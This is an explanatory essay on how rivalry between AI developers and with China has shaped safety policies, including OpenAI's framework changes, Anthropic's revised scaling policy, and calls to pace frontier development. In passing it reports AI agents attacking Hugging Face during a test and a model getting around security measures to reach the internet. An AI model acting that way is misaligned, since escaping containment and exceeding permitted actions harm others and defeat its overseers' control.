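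Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk, would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards. The old and new ratings measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. Under the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the rating that decided whether a model could be released took its safeguards into account. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI rates what a model is able to do and then chooses safeguards to match. A model that is able to explain how to make a biological weapon, but has safeguards that reliably prevent it from doing so, could be "medium" under the old rules and "high" under the new ones without being any more dangerous.

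The clause about rivals is a real loosening, though. It applies to developers in any country, so an American company with weak safeguards could trigger it. Chinese developers may be the most likely to do so because they publish the weights of many of their best models, and people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

A reasonable argument for such a clause is that a developer protects few people by withholding its own model if anyone can already get the same dangerous help from another. However, two developers can each use the other's carelessness as an excuse, and a second poorly guarded model gives attackers an alternative if the first company fixes its own. OpenAI's third condition should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition.

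The clause may also matter less because the rest of the framework is not very strict. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed what the framework's wording commits OpenAI to and reached the conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. However, OpenAI took its thresholds seriously at least once after adopting the clause. In August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives this as one reason for strengthening the company's monitoring and containment.

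### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from about the time of the 2025 revision that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that some testers had less than a week to check an upcoming model.

In this case, it was mostly journalists who gave competition as the reason. OpenAI said that automated tests let it keep up with more frequent releases. Both explanations could be true, since a company under pressure has more reason to automate. Automation can also make a short test as good as a long one for checking whether a model refuses a known list of harmful requests.

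It helps much less with questions that take people months to answer. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biological work, and found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A developer that releases models every few months would have to change its schedule to wait for this kind of evidence. The reports do not single out a Chinese rival or show whether the shorter tests missed anything.

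### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's revision of its safety framework in February 2026 went further. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The original 2023 policy required a temporary pause in training if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

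The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding standards are in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It explains this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not happened yet, and that it gave up its earlier promise because of competition it expected to face later.

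Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, and Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards it would eventually need were beyond any single company. For example, RAND considers it currently impossible to protect a model's weights against the most capable state hackers. A company with no rivals could not build that safeguard either. But without it, Anthropic might have had to pause under its old policy, and a pause is a much greater disadvantage when a competitor is close behind. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

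The immediate effect on safety was probably small. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which it said it had been able to adopt at reasonable cost. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. If its argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other developers already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

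Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. An Anthropic insider who pushed for the change replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions of the policy always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise.

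Anthropic had weakened a promise before without blaming competition. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it released a model at the third level in May 2025 without having defined the fourth in the detail it had promised, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Some commitments may fail because a company makes them before it knows what they will require.

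The new policy contains promises that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if, for example, it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
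| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise would rarely apply while OpenAI is so close. Even without any Chinese competitors, Anthropic would not have had a clear lead in August. Chinese developers matter more to the second promise, because one careless competitor in either country is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in the July 2026 version.

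### The postponed executive order

The White House reportedly postponed an executive order on AI in May 2026, giving the race with China as a reason. President Trump made a similar argument in September when he rejected calls for a slowdown. Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that Trump said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins".

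The rival here is clearly China, unlike in the two companies' policies. The effect on safety is harder to judge, because developers can still do voluntarily what the unsigned order would have required. Presidents also postpone orders because officials disagree about the text or companies object, and talk of a race is a convenient public explanation in either case.

### The missing Chinese case

No Chinese developer appears to have publicly cited a rival as its reason for changing a safety practice. The nearest thing to a documented decision is Z.ai's signing of the Seoul commitments in 2024, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. Z.ai does not appear to have kept that promise. It may have signed to reassure foreign customers, then not followed through because there was no penalty.

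Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data. This is closer to an action than a statement, because it probably made the model worse at a skill some customers would pay for. But Moonshot may also have wanted to avoid trouble with American or Chinese regulators.

A late Chinese release, such as Z.ai's next model, could be due to American chip rules rather than caution. Chinese developers publish few safety rules that outsiders could compare from one year to the next, so the lack of a Chinese case may reflect limited disclosure more than behaviour.

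### Calls to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that the signatories were naive about China, wanted rules to keep out competitors, and could stop the work themselves. The last objection is unfair to most of them, because an engineer cannot halt a training run by resigning.

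It is a better objection to a chief executive. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
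2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Some of these agreements would need government support because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

China affects the plan mainly at the third step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei argued a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supported limits on chip exports and unauthorised distillation. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa summarises the levels of international agreement he set out. The easiest would be a ban on clearly dangerous uses, followed by joint tests before release and then limits on how fast AI improves itself. A general slowdown or pause would be the hardest, and Amodei thought it unlikely soon because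 a country might cheat.

These views are milder than Anthropic's earlier ones. In a paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, the company had also concluded that a meaningful slowdown would require several leading laboratories in several countries to agree. In September Amodei still wanted such an agreement but no longer treated it as a condition for the first step.

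*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and it can be built safely. Amodei also wants the United States to work with China on safety without relaxing export controls. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would reject an indefinite pause even if every relevant country joined it. If so, the benefits of AI and the possibility of building it safely would be enough for Amodei to oppose a pause, and competition with China is not the deciding reason.

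#### The replies

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei within hours of the September essay and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk first replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He later said that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's idea is much weaker than Amodei's because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and keeping a model off the market would not prevent a similar accident.

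On 30 November, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Neither Hassabis nor Musk appears to have announced a delay in training.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objected to Amodei's November proposals on behalf of smaller companies. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of audits and tests, but businesses with many small custom models cannot. In August he had attacked a related idea, testing and approving models before release, by saying that China would win, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Congress could meet the objection about costs by exempting small developers, as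 Anthropic has suggested, but that would not satisfy someone who thinks that any delay at the largest companies helps China.

The Chinese reaction was hostile too. Chen reports that the state-backed *Global Times* called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" and argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of the technology. This response was predictable, given Amodei's support for export controls. It will be difficult to persuade the Chinese government to slow down as part of a plan that also aims to keep China behind.

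### Pledges and acts

On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," Amodei said, according to Hindustan Times. Moran reports another remark from that day saying that Anthropic aims to improve the industry whether it is "winning or losing at any given time".

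These promises are stronger than Anthropic's written policy, which lets the company proceed in some cases because its competitors are doing so. A speech does not amend the policy, since the board has to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic has to publish it. If the speech and the policy ever conflict, employees and evaluators can more easily hold the company to the policy.

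Several developers' acts are more informative:

- Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, apart from the preview it launched in April. Amodei later said this had probably cost the company much of a lead of several months.
- OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. One of its models had got around security measures to reach the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.
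- Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work.
- Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.
- More than 100 Anthropic employees are moving to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

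OpenAI's September pause followed an incident, while Amodei says that Anthropic's latest delay did not. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman write that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". They complain that OpenAI has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. To help with this, OpenAI will publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, although competitors could learn from it.

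Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the best case against reading much into Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Meanwhile it released new models on 22 September and 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the delay, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its October prospectus, so the delay was not a response to the listing-day pledge. The earlier disclosure makes the delay more credible, since a false statement in a prospectus could bring a lawsuit, but it also means the pledge has hardly been tested.

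The leading developer has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down, since a common limit on pace could preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its stock market listing when Amodei called for a slower pace. This motive explains the call for legislation better than it explains the six-week delay that Anthropic accepted alone. That delay was about twice as long as Anthropic's August lead over OpenAI, though starting training late may not delay the finished model by the full six weeks.

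No new American law had followed by early December, and the White House accord of September does not limit speed.

### Which rivals matter

| Decision | Rival named | Change for safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause, April 2025 | Any frontier developer | May adjust safeguards under four conditions |
| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | No particular rival | Less time for testers |
| Anthropic's new policy, February 2026 | Other frontier developers | No general promise to pause |
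| Postponed executive order, May 2026 | China | No new duties for developers |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Other laboratories, as a cost of pausing | Training stopped for a time |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Competitors, as a cost of waiting | Training starts at least six weeks later |

Politicians name China as the competitor, while developers' rules and explanations usually refer to other developers without naming a country. The developers may prefer a general term, so the wording alone does not prove that American rivals matter most to them.

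Amodei's proposed waiting periods are better evidence. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, even if no other company does, but Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. An American law would not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot. If Amodei is serious about the proposal, Anthropic would accept another 46 to 76 days of delay while its Chinese competitors remained free to continue, as long as OpenAI and Google had to wait as well.

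The pressure not to wait a few more weeks therefore seems to come mainly from other American companies. China matters more in decisions about whether to stop altogether, because its best developers were months behind in August and could use a long pause to catch up. Amodei's call for tighter export controls is consistent with this, since they would make a longer American delay less risky.
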